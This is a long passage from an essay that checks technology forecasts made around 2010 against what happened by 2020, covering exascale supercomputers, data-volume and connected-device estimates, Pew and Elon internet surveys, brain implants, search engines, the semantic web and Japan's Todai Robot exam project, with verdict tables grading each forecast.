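In 2007, DARPA asked a panel led by the computer scientist Peter Kogge what technology an exaflop computer would need by 2015. Such a machine performs a billion billion arithmetic operations a second. Roadrunner, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, became the first computer to reach a thousandth of that speed, a petaflop, in 2008. Kogge explained in IEEE Spectrum (2011) that the 2015 target allowed half the time the previous thousandfold step had taken.

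The panel reported in 2008 that existing trends would not produce an exascale machine by 2015. Power was the worst problem, since Roadrunner drew about 2.3 megawatts and a thousand Roadrunners would have needed the output of two large nuclear reactors. The machine would also have to run an enormous number of operations at once, keep working through constant component failures and move data to its processors fast enough. The panel was right to be pessimistic, as the fastest computer in the world at the end of 2015 ran at 34 petaflops. The tally leaves this case out because DARPA had asked a question rather than made a prediction, and because 2015 is too early.

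The US Energy Department, which runs the country's largest scientific computers, adopted the exaflop target with a later date. *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges*, a 2010 paper, gives the planning limits as delivery in 2018, a price under $200 million and power use below 20 megawatts. In November 2018 the fastest machine, the department's own Summit, reached 143.5 petaflops, about a seventh of the goal. By then the department had moved its date into the 2020s. In 2019 it announced two exaflop machines for 2021, and one of them, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reached 1.1 exaflops in May 2022.

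Frontier drew about 21 megawatts, very close to the limit set in 2010, and cost over $600 million, more than three times the cost limit. The planners correctly expected power to be the main constraint, but they were too optimistic about how quickly chips would become efficient enough to meet it. Frontier reached the necessary efficiency by using four GPUs for every CPU.

A supercomputer's official speed is for arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. In 2018 Summit ran a genomics calculation at 1.88 billion billion operations a second, which met the deadline on a loose reading, but it used much shorter numbers for most of the work. Anyone planning such a machine in 2010 would have meant 64-bit arithmetic. Two Chinese machines reportedly passed the forecast speed in 2021, which would still be late, and their operators did not submit them to the official ranking.

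### The data created in 2020

The market research firm IDC published yearly estimates of the "digital universe", all the digital information that people and machines produce in a year. EMC, which sold data storage, paid for the work. According to Free Government Information, IDC multiplied the number of devices and applications that could capture or create data by an estimate of how much each one produced. Copies counted too, so sending one photograph to ten people added ten photographs.

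In May 2010, *The Digital Universe Decade* (Gantz and Reinsel, 2010) forecast that 35 zettabytes, or 35 trillion gigabytes, of digital data would be created in 2020. The total was 0.8 zettabytes in 2009, up 62% from 2008, and was expected to reach 1.2 zettabytes in 2010 (HPCwire, *Digital Data Created in 2020 Forecasted at 35 Zettabytes*, 2010). Two and a half years later, IDC raised the 2020 forecast to 40 zettabytes (EMC, 2012).

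IDC later put the actual 2020 total at 64.2 zettabytes, so the 2010 forecast was too low by a factor of 1.8 and the 2012 forecast by a factor of 1.6. Some of the gap comes from the pandemic. IDC's estimates were 33 zettabytes for 2018 and 41 for 2019, and another year of growth at that rate would have given about 51. Compared with 51, the forecasts were too low by factors of 1.5 and 1.3.

The definition of the data also changed. The 2010 forecast covered data "created and replicated", while *The Digital Universe in 2020* (Gantz and Reinsel, 2012) counted data "created, replicated, and consumed", which also includes, for example, people watching television. IDC's later figures put the 2010 total at 2 zettabytes rather than 1.2. Growth may therefore be a better comparison than totals. By that measure the 2010 forecast was very good, since it implied a 29-fold increase over the decade and IDC's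 later figures show a 32-fold one.

An earlier IDC forecast was slightly low: *The Expanding Digital Universe* (Gantz, Reinsel and colleagues, 2007) forecast 0.988 zettabytes for 2010, and IDC later reported 1.2. These forecasts were not inflated, though one might have expected a storage company's to be. However, IDC was checking its own forecasts. Nobody else measured the total, so a mistake in the estimate of what each device produces would affect both the forecast and the reported outcome, and comparing the two would not reveal it.

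### Fifty billion connected devices

Hans Vestberg, the new chief executive of the Swedish network-equipment maker Ericsson, told a trade fair in February 2010 that the world would have 50 billion connected devices by 2020. Converge Digest's *Ericsson's Vestberg* (2010) notes that the figure included machines talking to other machines. Ericsson's *CEO to shareholders* (2010) calls the number a "vision" and bases it on the argument that anything that would benefit from a connection would get one, rather than on a count. It was a forecast rather than a goal, because Ericsson had no control over whether other companies connected their products.

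Cisco, the largest maker of internet equipment, calculated the same number in *The Internet of Things* (Evans, 2011). The paper started from 12.5 billion devices in 2010 and assumed that the total would double about every five years, which gives 50 billion in 2020. The starting figure was doubtful, since Cisco (2013) estimated two years later that only about 10 billion things were connected.

The research firm IoT Analytics counted 21.7 billion active connected devices at the end of 2020. Of these, 11.7 billion were things like meters, cars and speakers, and the rest were phones, computers and tablets. Ericsson and Cisco had both included phones and computers, so their forecast was 2.3 times too high, or 4.3 times too high if "Internet of Things" is taken to mean only the things. The forecast was more than a few years early, since the firm still counted only about 21 billion connected things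 in 2025. By 2016, Ericsson had lowered its forecast to 28 billion devices for 2021.

Both companies sold the equipment that would connect the 50 billion devices. IDC's sponsor had a similar commercial interest, but IDC at least started from a list of devices and revised its estimate every year.

### Did the forecasters beat a ruler?

The table compares the forecasts with the no-change baseline and with a simple extrapolation of the trends known in 2010. For half-pitch, the extrapolation starts from the roadmap's 45 nm for 2010 and reduces it by 30% every two years, as the industry had been doing. For clock speed, it continues the 22% annual growth of 1999 to 2007. For supercomputers, it starts from the fastest machine of November 2010 and assumes that speed grows a thousandfold every eleven years, the time between the first teraflop machine and the first petaflop one.

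| Quantity | No change since 2010 | Trend extended | Published forecast or goal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-pitch, 2020 | 45 nm | 8 nm | 11.9 nm | 18 nm |
| Peak clock speed, 2020 | 3.6 GHz | 26 GHz | 12.4 GHz (2009), 5.3 GHz (2011) | 5.3 GHz |
| Fastest supercomputer, November 2018 | 2.6 petaflops | 390 petaflops | 1,000 petaflops | 143.5 petaflops |
| Data created, 2020 | 1.2 zettabytes | 69 or 149 zettabytes | 35 (2010), 40 (2012) | 64.2 zettabytes |
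| Connected devices, 2020 | 12.5 billion | 50 billion | 50 billion | 21.7 billion |

The roadmap committees did much better than simply extending past trends would have, because they knew why those trends were ending. The Energy Department did worse. It expected the first exaflop machine in 2018, four years early, while extending the past trend would have given 2020. The department's date matches a faster trend charted in *Exascale Computing*, an Intel talk (Borkar, 2013), in which successive thousandfold increases in computing speed took 12, 11 and then 10 years. Ten years after Roadrunner, the first petaflop machine, would be 2018, but the next thousandfold increase took 14 years.

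Extending a past growth rate for data to 2020 gives very different results depending on the year chosen. The 50% rise IDC expected for 2010 leads to 69 zettabytes, and the 62% rise of 2009 leads to 149. IDC assumed growth would slow to about 40% a year, and it did. Cisco's forecast for connected devices extended the past trend and was off by a factor of 2.3. A forecast in 2011 that the number would stay at 12.5 billion would have been off by a factor of 1.7.

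### Verdicts

Error factors are in brackets.

| Claim | Who made it | Forecaster group | Year made | Deadline | Forecast or goal | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-pitch of 11.9 nm | ITRS | Firms | 2009 | 2020 | Goal | 18 nm (1.5, actual larger) | Partly correct |
| Transistors per processor grow about fivefold from 2013 | ITRS | Firms | 2009 | 2020 | Forecast | About twelvefold in Apple's phone chips (2.3, actual larger) | Too cautious |
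| Clock speed of 12.4 GHz | ITRS | Firms | 2009 | 2020 | Forecast | 5.3 GHz peak (2.3, predicted larger) | Wrong |
| Clock speed of 5.3 GHz | ITRS | Firms | 2011 | 2020 | Forecast | 5.3 GHz peak (1.0) | Correct |
| Game-machine chip passes 70 trillion operations a second | ITRS | Firms | 2009 | 2022 | Goal | 12 trillion in the fastest console (5.8, predicted larger) | Wrong |
| Exaflop computer | US Energy Department planners | Government bodies | 2010 | 2018 | Goal | 143.5 petaflops in 2018 (7, predicted larger); exaflop in 2022 | Late |
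| 35 zettabytes of data created | IDC | Firms | 2010 | 2020 | Forecast | 64.2, or about 51 without the pandemic (1.5 to 1.8, actual larger) | Partly correct |
| 40 zettabytes of data created | IDC | Firms | 2012 | 2020 | Forecast | As above (1.3 to 1.6, actual larger) | Partly correct |
| 50 billion connected devices | Ericsson | Firms | 2010 | 2020 | Forecast | 21.7 billion (2.3, predicted larger) | Wrong |
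| 50 billion connected devices | Cisco | Firms | 2011 | 2020 | Forecast | 21.7 billion (2.3, predicted larger) | Wrong |
| Existing trends will not deliver an exaflop computer | DARPA's panel | Government bodies | 2008 | 2015 | Forecast (comparison) | Fastest machine ran at 34 petaflops | Correct |
| 0.988 zettabytes of data created | IDC | Firms | 2007 | 2010 | Forecast (comparison) | 1.2 (1.2, actual larger) | Correct |

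## Did phones, virtual reality and brain interfaces spread as expected?

Forecasts of how people would use computers are harder to grade than forecasts of chip speeds. Many of the usage forecasts for 2020 come from online surveys by Elon University and the Pew Internet Project, part of the Pew Research Center. In three rounds, in 2007–08, 2009–10 and 2011, the organisers described possible futures and asked people which they expected. They published the results between 2008 and 2012, so these forecasts count toward the tally. An earlier round, in 2005–06, also covered 2020 and is used for comparison.

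In *Predicting the Internet*, Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) revisited eight of the predictions in December 2020 and judged many of them accurate. Rainie and Anderson had run the original surveys, so the review's figures are more useful than its judgements.

### What the percentages mean

To find experts for the 2007–08 round, reported in *The Future of the Internet III*, Anderson and Rainie (2008) contacted people who had published predictions about the internet between 1990 and 1995, and added others through technical bodies such as the Internet Society. They counted 578 respondents as experts, and another 618 people took part. Only 12% of participants called themselves research scientists. About four in five lived in North America, although some of the questions concerned the whole world.

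People chose whether to answer the survey, so the results don't show what internet experts in general believed. However, the shares of experts and other participants who agreed with each of the eight scenarios differed by no more than four percentage points, according to Elon University's *Experts and analysts assess the future of the internet* (2008).

Each scenario in that round was a paragraph containing several claims, and respondents could only agree or disagree with all of it. The organisers wrote the paragraphs to provoke comments, and noted under each result that the prediction was "not a formal forecast". In the later rounds respondents chose between two opposite scenarios, and many who picked one wrote that they expected some of both.

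The share of experts who agreed with a scenario is not a probability either, so it can't be used to calculate a Brier score. If every expert thought a scenario was 60% likely, 100% would agree with it. The verdicts below apply to the scenario most experts chose, which is the closest thing to a forecast.

The respondents worked for companies, universities, governments and consultancies, so none of the five forecaster groups fits them well. The table lists them under the open forecasting communities because they volunteered and gave their personal views.

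### Phones

The clearest scenario was that in 2020 the mobile phone would be the main internet connection for most people in the world, and the only one for a majority. Most of the experts (77%) agreed. This was not an obvious prediction, since only about 11% of mobile phones could go online in 2007.

Vogels and colleagues did not grade this scenario, but their figures help assess it. In 2019, 53.6% of the world's population used the internet. The phone could therefore be the main connection for most people in the world only if about 93% of internet users (50 ÷ 53.6) went online mainly by phone. It could be the sole connection for most people only if about 93% of users had no computer, but far more than 7% had one. The phone did become the usual way to go online, so the forecast was partly correct.

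In the same scenario, the poorer three quarters of humanity would make up at least half of all internet users, up from 30% in 2005. This was correct by 2019, when 53.6% of people were online. Even if everyone in the richest quarter was online, they would have made up only 47% of users, leaving 53% for everyone else.

Vogels and colleagues reviewed one phone prediction, from 2005–06, when 56% of experts agreed that mobile service would be available to anyone anywhere at extremely low cost. By the end of 2020, networks of at least 3G standard covered about 93% of the world's population. But service was not extremely cheap everywhere, as a gigabyte of data cost an average of $0.88 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and $75.20 in Zimbabwe.

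Some individual comments were more perceptive than the scenarios. Josh Quittner, an editor at Fortune, thought telephones would be relics by 2020. He expected people to carry some kind of screen for reading and to talk through a tiny earplug, which is a fair description of a smartphone with wireless earphones.

### Virtual and augmented reality

Virtual reality replaces what a person sees with a computer-generated scene, while augmented reality adds computer graphics to a view of the real world. In 2007–08, 55% of the experts agreed that by 2020 most well-equipped internet users would spend part of their waking hours in one or the other. Another 30% disagreed, and 15% did not answer.

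The organisers may have nudged people toward agreeing by how they introduced the question. They mentioned the popularity of online worlds such as Second Life, where users controlled cartoon figures of themselves, and repeated a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 80% of active internet users would have "virtual selves" by the end of 2011. They offered no sceptical forecast.

Vogels and colleagues found that the prediction had not come true. Some people used Snapchat's face filters or the game *Pokémon Go* every day, but most did not use augmented reality regularly, and even fewer were devoted users of virtual reality. Neither technology has since become a daily habit for most internet users, so the prediction was wrong. The 56% who in 2005–06 had expected virtual reality to make most people more productive than working in the real world were even more mistaken.

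Some respondents counted satellite navigation as augmented reality and social networks as virtual reality. By those definitions the forecast would be correct, but it would not have predicted anything new, because millions of people were already using both in 2008.

The minority who doubted the scenario were closer. Joanna Sharpe, a marketing manager at Microsoft, expected "5-10 percent, tops" of users to live as it described. The social media researcher danah boyd argued that people don't want to be immersed. They want to move around and stay in touch with friends and family, which is easier with a phone and harder with a headset. This is the survey's best explanation of why phones spread and headsets didn't. Susan Mernit, a former Yahoo executive, also doubted the scenario, but she told the organisers in 2020 that she had been judging by the consumer behaviour she saw around her. She had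 not foreseen how powerful and small computers would become.

Another scenario had people talking to their devices, which the next section covers, and "air-typing" on projected keyboards that only they could see. Overall, 64% of the experts agreed with the scenario. Nearly everyone who commented on touch expected it to succeed, and several pointed out that the iPhone was already on sale, but opinion on air-typing was mixed. Sceptics said that typists need to feel the keys and that the laser-projected keyboards of the day were inaccurate. Air-typing never became common, so the experts who agreed with the whole scenario were wrong about that part.

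### Online software and working hours

Cloud computing means running programs and storing files on distant servers reached over the internet. In the 2009–10 round, 71% of 895 respondents agreed that by 2020 most people would do their work with online applications such as Google Docs and with smartphone apps, rather than with software running on a general-purpose PC (Pew Research Center, 2010). But their comments show that most expected a mixture, with some work moving online and some staying on the PC.

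The comments were right. By 2019 office workers routinely kept email and shared documents online, but they still worked mostly at a PC, often in installed programs such as Excel. The statement was therefore partly correct. Its second half, which MarketingProfs quotes, predicted that new developers would write mainly for phones and the web. That came true, although the shift was well under way in 2010.

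Another scenario was partly correct, though the pandemic makes it harder to score. In 2007–08, 56% of the experts agreed that by 2020 office workers in rich countries would have "willingly eliminated" the line between working hours and personal time. Vogels and colleagues called this "indisputably true in 2020" because COVID-19 had sent so many people home to work, but lockdowns are weak evidence that workers did so willingly. In 2019 people answered work email at home and took work calls on their own phones, though most still had recognisable working hours.

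The scenario with the most support in that round, at 78%, was that engineers would keep refining the original internet rather than replace it, and they did. The tally excludes it because it is a forecast of no change.

### Smarter people and better societies

In a 2009–10 survey reported in *The Future of the Internet* (Anderson and Rainie, 2010), 81% of the 371 long-standing experts and 76% of all respondents agreed that by 2020 the internet would have "enhanced human intelligence". The full statement added that people would become smarter and make better choices, and that the writer Nicholas Carr was wrong. Carr had argued in a magazine essay, "Is Google Making Us Stupid?", that searching and skimming were weakening his ability to concentrate.

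Nobody can say whether the 81% were right. Vogels and colleagues note that intelligence has no standard definition, and they cite a 2019 research review with evidence for both sides. It found signs that internet use harms attention, as Carr feared, but also that it lets people draw on more knowledge than they hold in memory. Carr said in 2020 that newer research supported him. Jamais Cascio, the futurist who had argued against him, said he had entirely missed the internet's effect on emotion.

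Even an agreed test of intelligence would not have shown whether the prediction came true. The prediction was that the internet would cause an improvement, and nobody can test how people in 2020 would have done without it. A usable forecast would have named a test, a group of people and a comparison, such as reading scores in places that got fast internet early and places that got it late. One respondent, Alex Halavais, called the question flawed because the internet would make intelligence different.

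The 2011 round's question about big data, then the fashionable term for collecting and analysing very large sets of information, cannot be scored for a similar reason. Of 1,021 respondents, 53% chose a scenario that ended by calling big data a "huge positive for society in nearly all respects", 39% chose one that called it a big negative, and 8% chose neither (MediaShift, 2012). Both scenarios assumed that big data would arrive, which it did, and respondents disagreed over whether people would be glad of it.

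### The question nobody asked

The organisers asked about phones, virtual worlds, voice and touch, copy protection, the design of the internet, cloud computing, anonymity, "smart systems" and the semantic web (a plan to label web pages so that programs could interpret them). They did not ask about machine learning in any of the three rounds. The closest they came was the phrase "human and machine analysis of large data sets" in the big data scenario, which gilpress quotes in *The Future of Big Data*.

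The 2009–10 survey reported in *The Impact of the Internet on Institutions in the Future* (Anderson and Rainie, 2010) included people who could have answered questions about these technologies, such as Google's Peter Norvig. The organisers published his views on whether Google makes people stupid and whether institutions would become more responsive. In the same round, 80% of respondents agreed that the popular gadgets and applications of 2020 would often come "out of the blue".

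### Brain implants

In November 2009 journalists reported a bolder forecast from Intel. The trade magazine CIO wrote that people would not need a keyboard or mouse by 2020, because sensors in their brains would let them open documents and surf the web by thought. The date appears only in the reporter's own words. The Intel scientist Dean Pomerleau said that people might "eventually" accept implants, and his superior Andrew Chien called them "well within the scope of possibility". Popular Science's *Intel Wants Brain Implants in Its Customers' Heads by 2020* (2009) describes the implants as something the laboratory aimed to develop, which would make the claim a goal rather than a forecast.

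Pomerleau's team, which included researchers from two universities in Pittsburgh, worked with scanners that track blood flow in the brain. When two people think of a bear, similar areas become active, so in principle a computer that has stored the pattern for "bear" can recognise it in a new scan. These scanners fill a room, so the team planned to move to a headset and then to a tiny implant. Simple headsets were already on sale, and CNN's *The future of brain-controlled devices* (2009) mentions two toys that used them, Mindflex and the Star Wars Force Trainer.

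Intel's technology chief, Justin Rattner, went further in 2010. Scott's *Mind reading computers by 2020* reports his view that machines could come to understand human thought directly, and quotes him saying that Intel's 2020 developer conference "seems like a reasonable stop for that". Rattner admitted that Intel had no business plan for it. His prediction can't be scored because he didn't say how much a machine must understand, and scanners could already distinguish some thoughts from others by then.

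The claim about implants was wrong. Fewer than 100 people worldwide had brain-computer implants in 2025, according to The Debrief. Elon Musk's company Neuralink operated on its first patient in January 2024. Its device records electrical activity through threads that a robot inserts into the brain, and software turns the signals into commands. UCLH's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant* describes a man with motor neurone disease who moved a cursor by thought the day after his surgery in October 2025.

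By November 2026 Neuralink had more than 30 participants, and the US Food and Drug Administration had just approved its first pivotal trial, the kind of study a company uses to seek permission to sell a device. The trial is for people with ALS, a form of motor neurone disease. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the implant is still experimental.

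The technology therefore works for people who cannot use their hands. Intel was mainly wrong about who would want it. Chien argued that people had once seen no need to carry a computer and now would not put theirs down. But anyone can try a phone and return it, while an implant requires brain surgery and gives a healthy person little that a touchscreen doesn't. Most of the Pew and Elon respondents who expected people to control computers by thought were more careful and did not say it would happen by 2020.

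### Verdicts

Percentages are the shares of Pew and Elon's respondents who chose the scenario.

| Claim | Who made it | Forecaster group | Year made | Deadline | Forecast or goal | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone is the main, and for a majority the only, internet connection of most people in the world | 77% of experts | Open forecasting communities | 2008 | 2020 | Forecast | Usual way online, but only 53.6% of people used the internet in 2019 | Partly correct |
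| Poorer three quarters of humanity are at least half of internet users | 77% of experts | Open forecasting communities | 2008 | 2020 | Forecast | At least 53% in 2019 | Correct |
| Most well-equipped users spend part of the day in virtual or augmented reality | 55% of experts | Open forecasting communities | 2008 | 2020 | Forecast | Most people did not use either regularly | Wrong |
| Air-typing is a common sight | 64% of experts | Open forecasting communities | 2008 | 2020 | Forecast | Never became common | Wrong |
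| Office workers in rich countries willingly merge work and personal time | 56% of experts | Open forecasting communities | 2008 | 2020 | Forecast | Some blurring by 2019; much more in the pandemic | Partly correct |
| Most people work in online or phone applications, not PC software | 71% of respondents | Open forecasting communities | 2010 | 2020 | Forecast | A mixture of the two | Partly correct |
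| New developers write mainly for phones and the web | 71% of respondents | Open forecasting communities | 2010 | 2020 | Forecast | They did | Correct |
| Internet use has enhanced human intelligence | 81% of experts | Open forecasting communities | 2010 | 2020 | Forecast | No agreed measure | Unscorable |
| Big data is a huge positive for society | 53% of respondents | Open forecasting communities | 2012 | 2020 | Forecast | No agreed measure | Unscorable |
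| Brain implants replace keyboard and mouse | Intel researchers, as reported | Firms | 2009 | 2020 | Forecast (a goal in some reports) | Fewer than 100 people with implants in 2025; none on general sale in 2026 | Wrong |
| Machines understand human thought directly | Justin Rattner, Intel | Firms | 2010 | 2020 | Forecast | Depends on what counts as understanding | Unscorable |
| Very cheap mobile service for anyone, anywhere | 56% of experts | Open forecasting communities | 2006 | 2020 | Forecast (comparison) | 3G or better for 93% of people; prices varied widely | Partly correct |
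| Virtual reality makes most people more productive than the real world | 56% of experts | Open forecasting communities | 2006 | 2020 | Forecast (comparison) | No mass-market use | Wrong |

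## Did machines learn to search, translate and answer questions as expected?

In *2020 Visions* (Norvig, Relman and colleagues, 2010), the journal Nature asked contributors where their fields would be in ten years. Google's Peter Norvig wrote about search. In 2007 he had told Greene that people mostly liked Google's search box and ten results, but by 2010 he expected both to be replaced.

In *Science Breakthroughs by 2020*, Maital quotes the main claims. People would speak most of their queries, and "an experimental minority" would come from direct monitoring of brain signals. The search engine would return "a synthesis, not just a list". It would summarise and contrast the main approaches to a problem, translate any foreign documents, and rank the options or set them out in a table.

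### Speaking instead of typing

In 2008, 64% of the experts in the Pew and Elon survey agreed with a scenario in which people commonly talked to their devices by 2020. Hearst (2009), in *Emerging Trends in Search Interfaces*, thought keyboard typing might one day disappear. Two years later, in *‘Natural’ Search User Interfaces*, Hearst wrote that spoken queries would probably grow fast because people already talked into phones and touchscreens were awkward to type on. Speech recognition was also improving quickly, because companies were collecting huge numbers of recordings. Google ran a free directory-enquiries line from 2007 to 2010 partly to collect recordings.

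The experts of 2008 were right. Apple put its voice assistant Siri on the iPhone in 2011, and in 2017 Pew found that 46% of American adults used a voice assistant.

Norvig's forecast that most searches would be spoken by 2020 was wrong, and the share never came close to half. In May 2016 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Americans spoke about 20% of their searches in its mobile app and on Android devices. According to Google slides from that November, in the archive of the news publishers' association WAN-IFRA, more than half of all searches were made on mobile. If the American share held everywhere, people were speaking roughly one search in ten. A jump from there to a majority by 2020 would have been hard to miss, and in 2026 people still mostly type, even to chatbots.

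In 2011, Hearst named the main obstacle to voice search, which is that speaking disturbs people nearby. Better speech recognition doesn't solve that problem. Typing on a phone also got easier as search engines began predicting a whole query from its first few letters.

Voice assistants also did less than their makers had promised. MIT Technology Review (2020) expressed regret for having believed that Siri would be a "do engine" that could book a restaurant or a flight.

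The claim about brain signals can't be scored because an "experimental minority" has no minimum size, so a few volunteers in a laboratory would satisfy it. In April 2010, Matt Cutts, who worked on search at Google, said he had seen people trying to tweet with their brainwaves, which took about 20 minutes. On a loose reading, the forecast was close to true within three months of publication.

### From ten links to an answer

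Like Norvig, Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, expected search engines to answer questions. In August 2011 he wrote in Nature that search was about to make this move from retrieving documents, according to the Computing Community Consortium (2011). His examples, in a University of Washington press release, were the score in today's baseball game and the nearest restaurant with great sushi. He expected phones to force the change, since long lists of links are hard to read on a small screen. He also blamed the slow progress on "a curious lack of ambition and imagination".

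His laboratory used open information extraction. Earlier programs needed example sentences for every topic. Etzioni's program relied instead on a general model of how English sentences express information, as UCSF's *Search Needs a Shake-Up* (2011) explains. Verbs such as "invented" or "married" usually state how the nouns around them are related. From the sentence "Bell invented the telephone", such a program can store the three parts "Bell", "invented" and "telephone", and later answer "Who invented the telephone?" by finding the missing part.

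Etzioni wrote that keyword searching could "soon" look as quaint as electric typewriters and vinyl records, in a passage that LISNews reproduces. The tally excludes this forecast because it gives no date, but its direction was right. Google added a large database of people, places and things to its search engine in 2012, and by the middle of the decade it was showing factual answers on almost 20% of queries, according to Search Engine Land's *When Google's In Your Brain*.

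These answers were short facts, such as a date or a height. For complicated questions, people searching in 2020 still got a list of pages to read and compare, so the synthesis Norvig predicted had not arrived.

It arrived a few years later, through large language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using it every week. In May 2024 Google began placing AI-written summaries above its search results for American users, and in July 2025 it said the summaries reached more than two billion people a month. Google still listed links, though. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found a summary on 18% of their Google searches. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits when a summary appeared, compared with 15% when none did.

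A 2026 chatbot, asked how to treat a bad knee, will set out the main treatments, compare them in a table and draw on foreign research without being told to. This is very close to what Norvig described. The verdict on his prediction is "late", by about three or four years.

Translation was further along in 2020, when web browsers could turn a foreign page into readable English with a click. The quality had improved a great deal since 2010. Google switched to neural networks for translation in 2016 and reported about 60% fewer errors than with its older statistical system on several major language pairs. Norvig's prediction about translation was partly correct. He had expected the search engine to bring in foreign documents and translate them unasked, but searchers usually still had to find the foreign page first.

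In another prediction about quality, quoted by Moseman and Israel in *The 2010s*, Norvig said that search engines would stop relying on popularity and would mark down a site claiming that the Moon landings were a hoax because its premises are "at odds with reality". Google does rank astronomy sites above hoax sites. But it keeps its formula secret, so the prediction can't be scored, because nobody outside can tell whether Google checks a page's premises or mostly counts who links to it.

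Cutts made a much safer forecast of search in 2020 in the short video where he mentioned the brainwaves. Search Engine Roundtable's *Matt Cutts Predicts How Search Works In 2020 Ten Years Ago* (2020) marks three of his points correct and one partially correct. For one of the three, he said only that he didn't know whether search engines would connect to people's brains, which is not a forecast. He correctly predicted that people would always carry devices like cell phones but far more capable, and that much of their information would be in the cloud. He also imagined that results would be much more relevant because the search engine knew a person's location and past clicks, but only location turned out to matter much.

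Cutts's predictions were more accurate, largely because he described things that had already begun. But a reader in 2010 would have learned more from Norvig about where search was going.

### A web that machines could read

Etzioni wanted software to work out the meaning of ordinary web pages, while Tim Berners-Lee, inventor of the World Wide Web, wanted a "semantic web" in which publishers labeled their own pages. A page about a film would carry hidden tags marking one number as the running time and another as the year of release. If every site used compatible tags, a program could combine facts from many sites without understanding English.

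In 2001 Berners-Lee and two co-authors illustrated the idea with a brother and sister whose mother needs physical therapy. A software agent gets the prescribed treatment from the doctor's agent and looks for well-rated clinics within 20 miles that her insurance covers. Then it tries to match the clinics' free appointments to the siblings' diaries.

Anderson and Rainie (2010), in *The Fate of the Semantic Web*, asked 895 respondents whether the semantic web would make a clear difference to average internet users by 2020. Of these, 41% said it would, 47% thought it would fall short of its creators' hopes and that average users would not notice much, and 12% did not answer. The 371 long-standing experts were more sceptical, with 52% expecting it to fall short and 38% expecting a clear difference.

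Many doubters were more concerned about people than computers. Tagging a page takes work that mostly benefits somebody else, and people also lie. David Sifry, who founded the blog search engine Technorati, thought false data and trust were the key problem, and he called a web of machines making better decisions for us "a pipedream".

The tags still spread widely. A University of Mannheim team found them on 44.3% of the 34.5 million websites in a 2020 sample, up from 37.2% a year earlier. Brinkmann (2025) reports them on 51% of the pages in an October 2024 sample. The sceptics had underrated site owners' incentive to add the tags, which search engines use to show details such as star ratings and cooking times under a link. On a web-standards mailing list, Carvalho (2023) calls schema.org, the most popular set of tags, the semantic web "as it exists today" and an enormous success.

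It was still far from the brother and sister's agent. Average users in 2020 saw tidier search results without knowing why. The sceptics were right, but they mainly predicted no change, so the tally leaves their forecast out.

In comments accompanying the vote, several respondents brought up machine learning unprompted and gave a fair description of what later happened. Hal Eisen, an engineering manager at the search company Ask.com, was certain that AI would accomplish many of the semantic web's goals, and thought tagging was the wrong way to get there. César Córcoles, who taught at a university in Barcelona, expected meaning to come from data mining and other statistical techniques. His colleague Ismael Peña-López suggested that brute force, with more data and more computing power, might beat cleverer methods.

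Others based their forecasts on AI's past. Chris Dede, a Harvard professor of learning technologies, saw little progress on the underlying problems in decades and no reason to expect a breakthrough in the next one. Jonathan Grudin of Microsoft Research called the semantic web the latest in a long line of futile AI projects and didn't expect it even by 2030. At the other extreme, Patrick Tucker of *The Futurist* magazine repeated a prediction that conversational search would replace keywords within five years. That was far too early, though the idea looked much more plausible by 2026 than it had in 2015.

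### The Todai Robot project

Japan's National Institute of Informatics set the period's most concrete targets for machines that understand language. In 2011 it began a project named after the University of Tokyo, or Todai, which has the country's hardest entrance exam. *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo* (Tainaka, 2013) gives the targets as a high score by 2016 on the National Center Test, a multiple-choice exam that applicants sit first, and a pass in 2021 on the university's own exam, which requires written answers. The institute set these as goals rather than forecasts, because it wanted a shared problem to reunite AI researchers, who had drifted into separate specialities since the 1980s.

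The project built only software, not a physical robot. Yusuke Miyao, one of its leaders, argued that an exam was a better challenge than a board game. Beating a professional at shogi, or Japanese chess, is far harder for a person than getting into the University of Tokyo, but it is easier for a computer because shogi has clear rules. Miyao thought a primary school exam would be harder still for a computer. Asked how long a factory that builds 3 cars a day takes to build 12, a child sees at once that the question calls for division, but a program that knows nothing of cars or factories struggles to turn the sentence into a formula.

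The team built different programs for different subjects:

- In mathematics, a program translated the question into logical expressions, derived a formula from them, and passed the formula to a solver, which is software that works out the answer by algebra. Takuya Matsuzaki, who worked on this part, said the design could in principle handle about half of the Center Test's questions.
- In physics, a program simulated the situation in the question. If a weight hung on a spring, it ran the simulation with different settings and picked the answer closest to the result.
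- In history and social studies, the program compared each statement in the exam with its stored texts to decide whether they meant the same thing.

Researchers sometimes made the task easier for the systems. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019), a paper on a later exam-taking program, notes that they modified or annotated some Todai questions beforehand.

The results of the fourth mock exam came out in November 2016. The program got a deviation score of 57.1, no better than the year before, according to *AI project shifting focus after robot flunks university exam again* (2016). Japanese schools use these scores, which have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, to compare candidates. If the marks follow a bell curve, 57.1 is higher than about 76% of candidates' scores, and the top 1% starts at about 73.

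The program had improved in physics but got worse in mathematics. It did very well in history, where it could search large amounts of text for the right fact, and badly in English. DOGObooks' *Japanese AI Robot To Get A "Real" Job After Failing University Entrance* (2016) gives its English results as 36.2% for the verbal part and 50.5% for writing. These are probably also deviation scores, which would make its writing about average.

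The institute then gave up on the University of Tokyo, although an interview published by the Government of Japan (2016) in February had still given 2021 as the target date. According to The Japan Times (2016), the project's director, Noriko Arai, said AI was bad at questions requiring "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". The team turned to narrower work, including written answers.

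This was a sensible decision. Each program could only answer the kinds of question its builders had planned for, and new kinds could always come up. Five more years of adding rules and solvers would probably have added only a few points. Arai's diagnosis was right about the systems of 2016, but it soon stopped being true of AI in general.

### Language models on the same exam

By 2019 programs based on language models were passing school tests. Aristo, the subject of *From 'F' to 'A'*, got more than 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in New York's science exam for 13- and 14-year-olds. But no program could pass the University of Tokyo's exam by the deadline of March 2022, the end of Japan's 2021 fiscal year.

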